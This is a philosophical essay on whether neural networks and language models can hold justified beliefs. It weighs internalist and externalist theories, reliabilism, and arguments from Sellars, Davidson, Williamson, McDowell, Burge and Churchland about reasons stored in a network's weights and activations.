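# Can a Neural Network's Beliefs Be Justified? Reasons Stored in Weights and the Dispute between Internalists and Externalists

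## Justified belief and trained networks: the terms of the question

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, asks what makes a belief justified, which roughly means held on good enough grounds. Philosophers developed their answers with humans in mind, and humans can often say why they believe something. A trained neural network is a computer program that has learned from examples and stores what it learned as a very large collection of numbers. It often cannot give the grounds for an answer. Whether such a program can have justified beliefs depends partly on how networks work and partly on what justification requires, which philosophers were debating long before anyone built a language model.

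Someone asks a language model, a network trained on text to produce text, where the Koraku-en garden is, and it correctly answers "Okayama". It can do so because training on a great deal of text adjusted its numerical weights. The difficulty is that nothing in the model records which texts were responsible, as a sentence like "Koraku-en is in Okayama, according to this guidebook" would.

### Beliefs and their grounds

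To believe a proposition is to take it as true. A proposition is the content of a declarative sentence, which can be true or false and can serve as a premise in an argument. "Koraku-en is in Okayama" and its Japanese translation express the same proposition. Evidence is whatever bears on whether a proposition is true, such as a map or a stranger's directions. Justification is harder to define, but it separates a well-supported belief from a lucky guess. A belief can be true without being justified, as when someone feels sure of a lottery number and turns out to be right. It can also be justified but false, as when someone carefully reads a misprinted map. So a network's score on a quiz does not settle whether its beliefs are justified, though on some theories the score is relevant.

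Having grounds for a belief is also different from using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* illustrates this with Alice, who has evidence that housing prices will rise but has not yet thought it through. She has justification to believe that prices will rise, even though she doesn't believe it. Her belief would be justified only if she held it because of the evidence. If she believed it because of a horoscope instead, she would still have justification to believe it, but her belief would be unjustified. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the grounds it rests on "basing". They disagree about what basing consists in, though many think it involves a causal link.

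Philosophers call justification to believe "propositional justification" and justified belief "doxastic justification". The word "propositional" refers to the proposition being supported, and the support need not come from other propositions. A visual experience might give a person propositional justification for "the wall is red" even if the experience isn't a proposition. Anything that supports a belief without having the form of a proposition is a non-propositional justifier, and philosophers dispute whether any exist. The dispute bears directly on neural networks, because a pattern of numbers doesn't look much like a premise.

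Suppose the training text in the garden case included dozens of accurate guidebooks. If text that the model can no longer consult still counts in its favour, the model may have justification to believe that Koraku-en is in Okayama. But its answer might come from what the guidebooks reported, or from a shallow association between famous gardens and a handful of city names. The answer would be the same either way, but the belief would have a different basis, so it might be justified in one case and not in the other.

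### Two believers alike inside

In the main dispute about justification, internalists hold that if two believers are alike inside, the same things are justified for both of them. Externalists hold that two such believers can differ in justification because of something outside their perspective, such as how each came by the belief.

Internalists read the word "inside" in two ways. Access internalists count only what a believer can become aware of by reflection. Some of them require awareness of the grounds alone, while others also require that the believer be able to tell whether those grounds are good enough, which is much harder for a machine or a child. Mentalists count the believer's mental states, whether or not they are accessible by reflection. If two people differ only in a mental state that neither could ever become aware of, a mentalist can allow that difference to affect what each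 has justification to believe, but an access internalist can't.

Externalism is defined negatively, so it includes any theory on which outside facts make some difference to justification, even one that also requires good reasons within the believer's reach. The best-known version is Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that on this view the believer does not have to reflect on the basis of the belief. The belief's causal history justifies it, whether or not the believer understands that history.

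Philosophers have to imagine exact duplicates of people, but anyone with a network's file can copy it. An ordinary copy shares the original's history, so it doesn't distinguish internalism from externalism. That requires two networks with identical weights and different histories. Suppose one learned from sound reference works, and the other, by a freak coincidence, reached the same weights from text by a prankster who made everything up and happened to be right. Given the same question, both compute the same thing. An internalist of either kind should judge their answers equally justified (unless knowledge itself counts as a mental state, which a few philosophers accept and most internalists resist). A reliabilist can say that the first network's belief is justified and that the second network merely got lucky.

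Being inside a machine does not make something internal in the epistemologist's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that epistemologists and philosophers of mind draw the line between internal and external in different places. The acidity of a person's blood is inside the body, so a philosopher of mind may call it internal. An epistemologist counts it as external, because nobody can discover it by reflection and it does not directly shape anyone's view of the world. A network's stored numbers may be in the same position. If the network has no way to become aware of them, an access internalist has to treat them as external. A mentalist first has to decide whether the numbers make up mental states or only keep the machine running.

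The dispute is also mainly about justification to believe. Many internalists accept that a justified belief is based on grounds, and that this basing may involve causes that reflection cannot reveal. So evidence that training caused a network's belief in the right way would not refute internalism, because an internalist could accept it and still ask what grounds the network had.

### Weights, activations and training

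Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how a neural network works without much mathematics. The network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from units in the layer before, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results, adjusts the total by a fixed rule and passes it on. The connection strengths are called weights, and the numbers the units compute are called activations. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change with each input and last only while the network is processing it.

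A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, and at every layer it updates that list with information from other tokens, so the list for "Koraku-en" comes to reflect that the surrounding sentence is a question about location. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. "Okayama" appears because the weights gave it a high probability after that question.

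Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that came next would have received a slightly higher probability, and repeats this over text that can run to trillions of words. Engineers do not enter individual facts by hand. In post-training, developers train the model further on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers, so that it favours replies people find helpful and honest.

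A model's belief about Koraku-en, if it has one, could be in its weights or its activations. Philosophers distinguish dispositional beliefs, which people have even when asleep, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply this distinction to networks: the weights would store dispositional representations, and the activations would carry occurrent ones when a prompt calls them up. They use it to answer an objection based on the work of Grace Helton, who argues that people believe something only if they can change their mind about it when faced with strong counter-evidence. Users cannot change a model's weights by arguing with it, but they can change its activations, since models take up new information within a conversation. So a network might have occurrent beliefs even if the representations stored in its weights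 are fixed, and therefore neither count as beliefs nor fall under rational requirements.

The belief that needs justifying would then be the one the model forms when someone asks about the garden. The weights would be part of what produces that belief, and asking whether they are justified would make no more sense than asking whether a person's optic nerve is justified.

### Whether networks have beliefs at all

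All of this assumes that networks have states which work as beliefs. Philosophers who examine the assumption mostly start from one of two views. Interpretationists say that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the best way to explain what it does, whatever goes on inside it. Representationalists require internal states that represent things in the world and play the right causal role.

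*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for counting a model's internal state as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the state mostly tracks the truth on subjects where the model ought to be well informed. Coherence means that the state is logically consistent, so that a model which represents "Paris is in France" as true also represents "Paris is not in France" as false, and that it doesn't change when a sentence is reworded. Uniformity means that one method of reading the state works across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. Use means that the model relies on the state in working out what to write.

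Researchers look for such states with probes, small separate programs that predict from a model's activations whether the model treats a sentence as true. Accuracy alone is a poor guide. One early probe scored above 80% on common facts, but its score fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to the test. This suggests that the probe was detecting a feature that only correlated with truth in the original list. Other work found that the pattern marking truth shifts between closely related kinds of statement, which counts against uniformity. Some evidence of use comes from experiments in which researchers altered the supposed truth pattern and checked whether the model's true-or-false judgements got worse. Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether any model met all four conditions.

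Herrmann and Levinstein also considered, but decided against, the condition closest to justification. It would require a model's beliefs to be reasonable given its training data and prompts, rather than mostly true. A developer who filled the training data with falsehoods could then produce a model with terrible but reasonable beliefs. They find this condition philosophically tenable but hard to test, and they point out that true beliefs explain a model's success better than reasonable ones do. Their choice is sensible for measuring belief, but it means that a state could pass all four tests without settling whether it is justified.

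Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, add a condition that no probe could check. They argue that a belief has truth as its standard of correctness. Someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant makes a mistake by believing they are, but not by imagining it. Pre-training shapes a model's internal states to match the statistics of text, so a false state that helps with prediction is working as it should. Such a state isn't a belief, even if it belongs to a detailed representation of the world. When human raters reward truthful answers in post-training, truth can become part of what the model's states are for, and those states can become beliefs.

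A common reply to sceptics who say that a language model only predicts the next word doesn't address this argument. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that one can't tell from the goal of a training process how the trained system meets it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans still track the truth at least some of the time. Millière and Buckner call the sceptics' inference the "redescription fallacy". Hofweber and colleagues can agree with all of that, because they distinguish tracking the truth as a means to some other end from having truth as the standard. However, their account has an odd consequence for the duplicates. If training history decides whether a state is a belief, then two networks with identical weights could differ in whether they believe anything at all, and history would matter even before the question of justification arose.

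Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. A model may answer differently when a question is slightly reworded, which makes it hard to attribute a stable view to it. They suggest in response that each conversation may involve a separate believer, or that the model's views may be stable while its statements depart from them. They conclude that models do have internal representations, but that the evidence on whether they have full beliefs and desires is inconclusive.

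Newer evidence reduces the worry about instability, at least for strong models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who the hidden werewolf is in a party game, and how a social science experiment came out. For each case they asked 16 differently framed questions. Some asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some offered a bet at stated odds. They tried to explain all the answers to a case with a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They inferred that number from the probability answers alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models did much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers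 per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

This is good evidence that the idea of belief is useful for predicting what strong models do, which is most of what an interpretationist requires. It is weaker evidence about Okayama, because the model was given a description of the case every time. The steadiness was therefore in judgements formed on the spot, and it may not carry over to facts stored in the weights. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief shifts as it reasons, which fits the suggestion that some beliefs are specific to a particular conversation.

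A model can also behave steadily without being strictly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated a model's confidence from its internal representations and found little exact agreement with the formal theory of probability it tested. The paper treats coherence as a matter of degree and states that its estimates are not direct observations of a unique set of confidences inside the model. The two results are compatible because, for models as for people, a single number can predict most behaviour even when confidences do not add up precisely.

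Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) argue in *The Epistemological AI Turn* that attributing belief or justification to a language model is a category mistake, like asking what a number weighs. They define belief as a mental state, a stance of assent toward a proposition, and argue that machines have no mental states and so cannot believe anything unless we redefine the word. They also reject three possible sources of justification. A model can write out steps before it answers, but those steps outline how the answer came about and give no reason to think it correct. Checking an answer against sources only moves the demand for justification to the sources. The explanations that engineers draw from a model describe its behaviour without supplying rational support.

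If this is right, the model's answer about the garden cannot be assessed as justified or unjustified, just as a toaster, in an example from Hofweber and colleagues, is neither rational nor irrational.

Functionalists reply that a state counts as a belief because of what causes it, how it combines with other states and what it leads the system to do, regardless of whether the system is made of neurons or silicon. On this view, whether machines have mental states has to be investigated, and the conditions above are an attempt to do so, whereas Krzanowski and Lipińska assume the answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that debunking arguments against machine mentality tend to share this flaw, because they beg the question against anyone who accepts that machines have some mental states. Its own modest position allows attributions of mental states that carry few metaphysical commitments.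 Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness will not accept that such attributions are enough, and functionalists have no experiment that would change their mind.

The charge of category mistake is more persuasive about justification than about belief. A written-out chain of steps doesn't prove good grounds, and this point doesn't depend on any claim about minds. But Krzanowski and Lipińska test models against the classical definition of knowledge as justified true belief, with justification understood as reasons or evidence, and they leave rival theories aside. They note that one of these, reliabilism, allows for the possibility of knowledge in animals and machines. So they could show at most that networks lack the kind of justification that consists in having reasons, which externalists don't require.

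### The system and the person who relies on it

If someone reads the model's answer and comes to believe that Koraku-en is in Okayama, whether that person's belief is justified is a separate question from whether any belief the model has is justified. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the two to block the argument that models know things, and therefore have beliefs, because they give correct answers. People also learn words from dictionaries and can tell from tracks in the snow which animals passed by, but it doesn't follow that the dictionary or the snow knows anything.

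Either kind of justification can exist without the other. A user who has checked a model's answers on Japanese geography against an atlas many times has good grounds for trusting the next one, even if the model believes nothing. Conversely, a model might have a justified belief, by a reliabilist's standard, while a user who has no idea whether to trust it accepts its answer on a whim. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) defends the first possibility, arguing that a machine's lack of belief cannot by itself settle the standing of the human practice around it. Science has always used instruments and archives that believe nothing, and it relies on people to check what comes out of them.

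Much of the writing on language models and knowledge is about human knowledge. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, for example, defends an internalist standard on the ground that reflective knowledge, unlike mere reliability, explains how human knowledge accumulates. That may be correct about people and institutions, but a further argument is needed to show that a network's own beliefs have to meet the same standard.

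## Philosophical arguments on whether a reason must be a proposition

Many philosophers think that a reason for a belief must be able to serve as a premise, and that only propositions can. This view provides one argument for holding networks to a demanding standard. If it is right and justified belief requires reasons, then what training leaves in a network can justify its answer about Koraku-en only if it amounts to a proposition.

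Philosophers developed this argument to deal with human perception, and in particular with experiences such as seeing a red wall.

### The dilemma from Sellars

Perception matters here because foundationalists usually appeal to sense experience to stop a regress. If every belief needed support from another belief, the chain of support would have no starting point. Sense experience is supposed to support beliefs without needing support itself.

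The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, a set of lectures from 1956, attacked an early version of this idea, on which people are directly aware of items such as a red patch in their visual field. He pointed out that people sense particular things, such as patches, whereas what they know is facts, such as the fact that the patch is red. He then put together three claims that empiricists found attractive:

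- Anyone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to sense things. A newborn can do it.
- People do have to learn how to know that something is red, because this takes concepts.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. An empiricist who gives up the claim that sensing brings knowledge can still say that nobody could know the patch's colour without sensing it, though the sensing is not itself knowledge of the colour.

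Later philosophers, especially Laurence BonJour, turned this into a general argument against experience as a foundation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* (2016) gives a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. An experience either has a propositional content that it presents as true, as a belief does and a hope doesn't, or it has no such content.
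2. If it has no such content, it can't justify a belief.
3. If it has such content, it can't justify a belief unless it is justified itself.
4. So no experience can justify a belief without needing justification of its own.

Farley, in *The Sellarsian Dilemma*, explains the second step with an elk. The proposition that there is an elk on the lawn entails that there is a mammal on the lawn, but the elk itself doesn't entail anything. Like the elk, a bare sensation of pain has no propositional content, so it can't bear logically on a belief. The third step is about experiences that do have propositional content. Suppose someone believes there is a pot on the stove because they see that there is. Vision is sometimes wrong, so a critic can ask what reason the person has to trust it this time, just as the critic could ask for a reason to trust a belief.

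The same dilemma applies to a neural network. If its weights and activations have no propositional content, they are like the elk. If some of them amount to the claim that Koraku-en is in Okayama, someone can ask what justifies it.

### Beliefs and known propositions as the only reasons

Donald Davidson wrote in 1983, "Nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief." Polcyn (2011), in *Can Perceptual Experiences Justify Beliefs?*, breaks his argument into steps. Justification is inferential, and inferences hold only between propositional attitudes, which are states such as beliefs and desires that have a proposition as their content. Perceptual experiences aren't propositional attitudes, so nobody can infer a belief from an experience. Davidson therefore accepted that experiences cause beliefs without justifying them.

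Davidson also remarked that a causal explanation of a belief doesn't show why the belief is justified. That's true, but it can't rule out experiences as justification, since beliefs also cause other beliefs, and Davidson accepted that one belief can justify another. His argument against experiences depends on the claim that all justification is inferential, which reliabilists reject.

On this view, experience justifies nothing even in humans, so a network's lack of experience would not by itself keep its beliefs from being justified. The network needs further beliefs that support its answer, for example that guidebooks to Okayama describe the garden, and it has to hold the answer because of them. But if only other beliefs can justify a belief, a model trained on a large and consistent fantasy would seem to be justified in believing it. Davidson argued separately that any believer's beliefs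 must be mostly true, but that argument is at least as controversial as the view it would defend.

Timothy Williamson reached a similar conclusion by considering what evidence does. A hypothesis can explain evidence, and evidence can make a hypothesis more or less probable or rule it out by being inconsistent with it. Williamson argued that only propositions can serve as evidence in these ways. In a murder case, for example, the hypothesis explains the proposition that the knife is bloody, although a detective may call the knife itself evidence. Williamson went on to identify a person's evidence with the propositions the person knows.

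On Williamson's account, a network's evidence would be whatever it knows. If the model knows that Koraku-en is in Okayama, that proposition is part of its evidence and trivially supports itself. So we can't use the account to decide whether the model's answer is justified until we have settled whether the model knows it. Williamson also explains how people acquire their first evidence about the world by appealing to experience, which provides evidence but isn't evidence in his sense. Raleigh, in *Against an Inferentialist Dogma*, argues that this concession leaves little more than a disagreement over words, because the experience already serves as a reason. A network without experiences would need something else to serve as one.

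Raleigh finds that philosophers have asserted the inferential view of reasons far more often than they have argued for it. Some move from "reason" to "reasoning", as though every reason must have been a step in someone's reasoning. Reasoning takes people from justified beliefs to further ones, but it doesn't explain where the first justified beliefs came from. There are also apparent counterexamples. Having a headache seems to justify someone's belief that they have one, and it's hard to find an inference behind that belief.

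Hannah Ginsborg has one of the few developed arguments on the other side. Suppose that someone sees a brown package through a semi-opaque screen door, and the brown seems to belong to the door. They see the package and its colour, but the experience gives them no reason to believe that the package is brown. Ginsborg concludes that an experience can be a reason for this belief only if it represents that the package is brown, which is a propositional content. Raleigh explains the case differently, using an old puzzle about a speckled hen. People can see at a glance that the hen has more than five speckles but not that it has exactly 42, even if all 42 are in view, because they lack the ability to recognise that number. Such an ability might enable an experience to serve as a reason without the ability itself being a reason.

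That idea is promising for weights, which might also enable other states to support a belief. However, Raleigh's defence of non-propositional reasons depends on consciousness. He thinks a person's conscious contact with a red wall is well suited to justify the belief that the wall is red. He stresses that the contact must be conscious, because everyone stands in countless unconscious relations to facts that give them no justification. So someone could accept Raleigh's defence and still deny that an unconscious network has non-propositional reasons.

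### Experiences with content

John McDowell argued that experience can be a reason because, in adult humans, it has conceptual content, as belief does. A state has conceptual content if nobody could be in it without having the concepts needed to describe what it represents. For example, a person can't believe that snow is white without the concept of snow. On his view, when a person looks at a red wall, it appears to them that the wall is red, and they can then accept this or, if they suspect a trick of the light, decline to.

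The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) describes the best-known difficulty, which is that people can tell apart many more shades than they have colour concepts for. McDowell replied that they can always think of a shade as "that shade". His critics answered that a genuine concept must be reusable, and that people can distinguish two reds side by side without being able to recognise either moments later. Infants and animals also seem to perceive a good deal without having the concepts. McDowell accepted that their perception differs in kind from that of adult humans.

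If McDowell is right, a system without experiences lacks the main thing that connects human beliefs rationally to the world. It might have concepts and beliefs, but its beliefs would have only other beliefs for support, as in Davidson's account.

McDowell also has to explain why an experience with the content of a belief doesn't need justifying as a belief does. Farley, who defends a foundationalist view, borrows an example from Steup (2001), in *Foundationalism, Sense-Experiential Content, and Sellars's Dilemma*. If someone asks what justifies the belief that the coffee is sweet, "It tastes sweet" is a sensible answer, but it makes no sense to then ask what justifies its tasting sweet. Farley argues that this is because reasons can change beliefs but can't change how things seem. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length still look unequal even to people who have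 measured them. Since nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, nobody is obliged to justify how things seem to them.

The same defence would not show that weights can justify beliefs. Nobody can argue a network out of its weights during a conversation, so the weights may not need justification, but something can be exempt from that need and still justify nothing, like the elk. Farley uses a separate principle, phenomenal conservatism, to explain the power to justify. On this principle, if something seems true to someone and they have no evidence to the contrary, they have at least some justification to believe it. Most defenders of the principle take a seeming to be a kind of experience. The principle also faces a problem in the human case. If Jack looks angry to Jill only because she has an irrational fear that he is angry, her experience seems to deserve less weight than usual. That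 suggests that the origin of a seeming matters, which is awkward for anyone who hoped to explain justification without considering history.

Unlike McDowell, Christopher Peacocke argued that an experience can be a reason even if its content isn't conceptual. His example is seeing something square. The experience represents the object correctly or incorrectly, and if it does so correctly, the object is square and the belief that it is square is true. Peacocke thinks this makes the link between experience and belief rational. McDowell objected with the example of a skilled cyclist rounding a bend. The cyclist's movements are exactly what balance requires, and a physicist could explain why, but the cyclist doesn't make them for that reason, or perhaps for any reason. So an observer may be able to explain why a transition is the right one even though the person making it has no reason for it.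 Polcyn agrees with McDowell on this point, but not that experience is conceptual.

A network might well meet Peacocke's condition on content, since having correct or incorrect content doesn't obviously require experience. Theories of vision posit early stages that register sharp changes in brightness, and these stages represent things correctly or incorrectly without the person having the concepts involved or being aware of the stages. But few people would say that such a stage is the person's reason for believing that the wall is red. By the same standard, accurately representing something about Japanese gardens wouldn't be enough to make activations the network's reasons.

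Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, the best-known mentalists, hold that evidence consists of mental states, including experiences. On their view, a state's form matters less than whether it is part of the believer's mental life. In *The Evidence in Perception*, Hasan considers a related view that would partly satisfy Williamson. On this view, the evidence is a fact about the experience, such as the fact that something looks red, round and bulgy to me. A sentence can state this fact, which holds whether I am seeing a tomato or hallucinating one.

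A mentalist can therefore allow a system without experiences to have evidence, provided it has other mental states. If these are all beliefs, the fairy-tale problem returns. But if they include activations that represent the text of a prompt, the system has at least some evidence besides its own earlier conclusions.

### Burge on warrant without reasons

Tyler Burge, in *Entitlement* (2020), agrees with Davidson that reasons are propositional and that perceptual states are not reasons, but he denies that beliefs always need reasons. He uses "warrant" as the general term for the standing a belief needs to be knowledge. He reserves "justification" for warrant that comes at least partly from a reason, and calls warrant without any reason "entitlement". Most other philosophers use "justification" roughly as Burge uses "warrant", so entitlement is his account of how a belief can be justified,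 in the usual sense, without reasons.

On Burge's account, a person is entitled to a perceptual belief because of the process that leads from sensory stimulation through a perceptual state to the belief. The process must be reliable because of a competence that is connected to the subject matter non-accidentally, and that competence must be working properly on this occasion. The believer doesn't need to be able to describe the process or the competence. A belief can be false and still warranted, as when someone with healthy vision mistakes a convincing fake for the real thing. But if a benevolent scientist secretly connects someone to a machine that feeds them truths, the person's own competence does not warrant the resulting beliefs.

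These conditions clearly distinguish the two duplicate networks. The one that learned from sound reference works succeeds because its training was connected to Japanese geography, while the one that reached the same weights from a prankster's inventions succeeds by coincidence. The weights also differ from the benevolent scientist's machine, because without them there would be no network to attach a machine to.

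Still, a language model isn't an obvious case of entitlement. Burge developed the idea mainly for beliefs based on perception, and a model that receives only text has no perceptual states of the ordinary kind. He does extend warrant to inferences and other transitions between states, and to reliance on capacities such as memory, so a model might qualify on those grounds. But he also assumes that the competence belongs to a psychology, and Krzanowski and Lipińska would deny that a machine has one.

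Philosophers disagree about whether justification requires experience. Some people with damage to the visual cortex have a condition called blindsight: they report seeing nothing, yet can judge what is in front of them better than chance. Philosophers also imagine an improved version in which these judgements are as good as those made with normal sight. Reliabilists and those who appeal to proper functioning can count such judgements as justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers regard this as a strength of these theories and others as a clear defect.

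### Weights as evidence, stored conclusions or competence

The weights could be evidence for the answer about Koraku-en, a stored copy of it, or the competence that produces it.

Facts about a network's weights can be evidence for someone. A researcher who knew how a model had been trained might examine its weights, work out that the training text placed the garden in Okayama, and conclude that it is probably there. Hasan distinguishes evidence that reliably indicates something, which can exist without anyone having it, from evidence that someone has and that can justify their belief. An undiscovered fingerprint is evidence only in the first sense. The same is true of facts about the weights for the network itself, because it computes with its weights but doesn't ordinarily compute anything about them, just as people think with their synapses without consulting them. So treating the weights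 as the network's own evidence confuses what the researcher can learn from them with the evidence the network has.

It is more natural to say that the weights store a conclusion. This fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that the weights hold dispositional representations, and it would satisfy Davidson, because a stored belief can serve as a premise. However, the stored conclusion here, that Koraku-en is in Okayama, is also the answer. Using it to support the answer would be circular, and Burge notes that a circular argument can preserve truth without supporting its conclusion.

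Human memory suggests a better account. A memory normally preserves the support that a belief had when the person formed it, rather than adding new support. Someone who read a guidebook years ago, for example, had a reason for the belief at the time. A network may not have had one during training, because pre-training adjusted its weights to predict the guidebook's words, which didn't require it to believe that the guidebook was accurate or to conclude anything from it. If the network had no reason then, only an account like Burge's could make the stored belief justified from the start.

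Weights might also be neither evidence nor belief but a competence for getting from an input to an output. A famous argument for taking competences seriously comes from Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

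The Tortoise won't accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles now needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the list of premises never ends.

The usual moral is that drawing a conclusion takes more than premises. A reasoner also needs the ability to move from the premises to the conclusion, and this ability can't be another premise, because using that premise would require a further ability. Likewise, even if engineers could replace a network's weights with a list of sentences, something other than a sentence on the list would have to apply them to each new question. Part of what lies behind every reasoner's beliefs is therefore not propositional, so this can't be an objection to a network.

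How much this helps depends on what the network is doing. Suppose the prompt includes a guidebook page saying that Koraku-en is in Okayama, and the model answers from it. The premises are in the prompt, the activations may represent them, and the weights supply the ability to use them. This is very close to Carroll's case. But if someone just asks where the garden is, the prompt contains no premise that favours Okayama over Osaka, so the weights have to provide the information as well as the ability to use it. Carroll showed only that a reasoner needs something besides premises, not that it can do without them.

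An ability to draw inferences can also be faulty. Someone who regularly infers that it rained from "If it rained, the street is wet" and "The street is wet" doesn't need an extra premise to do so, but is still reasoning badly. So Carroll's regress shows that competences don't have to be premises, but it doesn't distinguish good competences from bad ones. In the guidebook case, one can check whether the text supports the answer. For the bare question, it's hard to see what could make the competence good except its reliability or the way it arose, and a defender of the network who appeals to either is no longer looking for the network's reasons.

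Davidson would call that changing the subject. Burge would disagree, because his question was always whether a belief has warrant, and he counts reasons as only one source of it. I think Burge's view is the better one for simple recalled facts, since people are often in much the same position when they recall the capital of France. But the defender should then admit that the weights are part of an argument that beliefs can be warranted without reasons, and are not themselves reasons.

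### Churchland's reliability without propositions

Paul Churchland wanted to remove propositions from the account of knowledge altogether. He argued that much of what people and animals know is know-how. A dog's knowledge of how to stay afloat, for example, doesn't depend on beliefs about buoyancy.

Churchland treated each possible setting of a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. Training moves the network from one point to another, and he located what the network knows, which he called its theory, at the point where it ends up. Two different settings can still amount to the same theory. To decide whether they do, he looked at a second space, with one dimension for each unit in a middle layer of the network. Each input produces a pattern of activations in that layer, which is a point in this second space, and a trained network tends to put similar things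 close together. On his account, two settings of the weights implement the same theory if they produce the same distances between these points.

Churchland compared this space of activations to a map. A street map succeeds when distances on the paper match distances in the town. Similarly, a network has "representational success", which was Churchland's replacement for truth, when distances between its activation patterns match similarities between things in the world. On this view, a network's knowledge is reliable if the mechanism that produces its activation patterns generally produces successful ones. A pattern cannot succeed on its own, because success consists in relations among many patterns.

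Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman, in *Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism* (2011), tested this idea on small networks that classified photographs of faces as male or female. Each network passed a photograph's 5,824 pixels through a layer of 60 units and produced one number, which counted as "male" if it was above 0.5. The researchers trained one network on 44 of their 89 usable photographs and tested it on the other 45, then swapped the two sets for a second network. Both classified about 89% of the new faces correctly. But when the researchers grouped the faces by how close together each network had placed them, the groupings differed in important ways. Two further networks, trained on all 89 photographs from different random starting weights, classified every one correctly, but their groupings still differed.

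By Churchland's test, these networks held different theories and did equally well with them. Guarini and colleagues point out that truth is different, since two inconsistent theories can't both be true, though they allow that Churchland might accept the difference. Their more serious objection is that they could measure the networks' reliability by counting correct answers, without knowing anything about the maps. A defender of Churchland could reply that any successful network must have a map that matches the world in some way, but the map still wouldn't help define reliability, because everyone would still be judging it by the answers. There is also no single right way to measure distance among faces. Two faces may be close by one mathematical measure and far apart by another, and the network classifies them equally well either way.

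The experiment is limited evidence, because the networks were tiny and groupings of this sort can change noticeably when the distances behind them change only a little. The maps may therefore have been more alike than they looked. The objection still holds, because it depends on the difference between being reliable and having an explanation of that reliability. Churchland's maps may be part of the explanation, but they fit the answer about Koraku-en less well than they fit faces or swimming, because "Koraku-en is in Okayama" is true or false regardless of what else the network has placed correctly.

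## Philosophical arguments on whether a believer must have access to its reasons

Suppose the activations that represent a guidebook page are good grounds for a model's answer that Koraku-en is in Okayama. They might support the answer even if the model couldn't detect, evaluate or describe them. Access internalists think the model's belief would then be unjustified, and some philosophers think justification requires more than access.

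### Four demands on a believer

From the least demanding to the most, philosophers have asked for the following:

1. *The grounds are mental states.* Mentalists ask only for this. A network would need states that count as mental, including something that supports its answer. If a user pastes in the guidebook page, the activations that represent it are a natural candidate. If the user just asks the question, the only candidate may be the stored answer itself.
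2. *The believer can become aware of the grounds by reflection.* A network would need a process that takes its own states as input and produces correct beliefs about them, such as "I'm going by the guidebook page". A lucky guess based on how language models usually work wouldn't count, because any outsider could make it.
3. *The believer can also tell whether the grounds are good enough.* Roderick Chisholm thought that people could work this out for any of their beliefs by reflecting on their own conscious state. A network would have to detect its grounds and then judge, for example, that guidebooks are usually right about where gardens are.
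4. *The believer can state the grounds in defence of the belief.* A network would have to offer its reasons when someone challenged it, and to offer them as a defence of what it believes, rather than as a plausible continuation of the conversation.

For people, these demands are roughly in order of difficulty. Toddlers have mental states long before they can reflect on them, and they can't defend their beliefs until later still. A language model can easily produce a paragraph of reasons, so doing so is poor evidence that it meets the other demands. A model can also meet some of the demands without meeting others. It might have an accurate sense of how likely its answer is to be right without knowing what the answer rests on. It would then have access to the adequacy of its grounds but not to the grounds themselves.

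### Duty, guidance and agency

Epistemologists often describe a justified belief as one that a person ought to hold, or can hold without neglecting a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument based on this idea. If two people are internally alike and form the same beliefs in the same ways, either both do their duty or both fail. So if having justification means being able to believe something without neglecting a duty, both must have justification to believe the same things. The argument is appealing because it seems unfair to fault someone for ignoring what they couldn't have detected.

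William Alston objected that people don't control their beliefs in the way that duties require. Nobody can believe that the moon is made of cheese just because someone offers them money. A network doesn't choose its beliefs either, so on this point it is no worse off than a person. Feldman and Conee, in *Internalism Defended*, also distrust the appeal to duty, and they offer an argument for internalism that doesn't rely on it. Mentalism can therefore be defended without duties. Access internalism would lose more support without them, because one reason to require detectable grounds in particular was that it is unfair to fault people for what they couldn't detect.

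Some internalists argue instead that if someone has done everything they could with the information they had, nobody can blame them for their belief, so it must be justified. Externalists reply that an excuse isn't a justification. Philosophers of law disagree about whether a person who injures a harmless stranger after reasonably mistaking them for an attacker is justified or merely excused. Externalists can say that a deceived believer is merely excused too.

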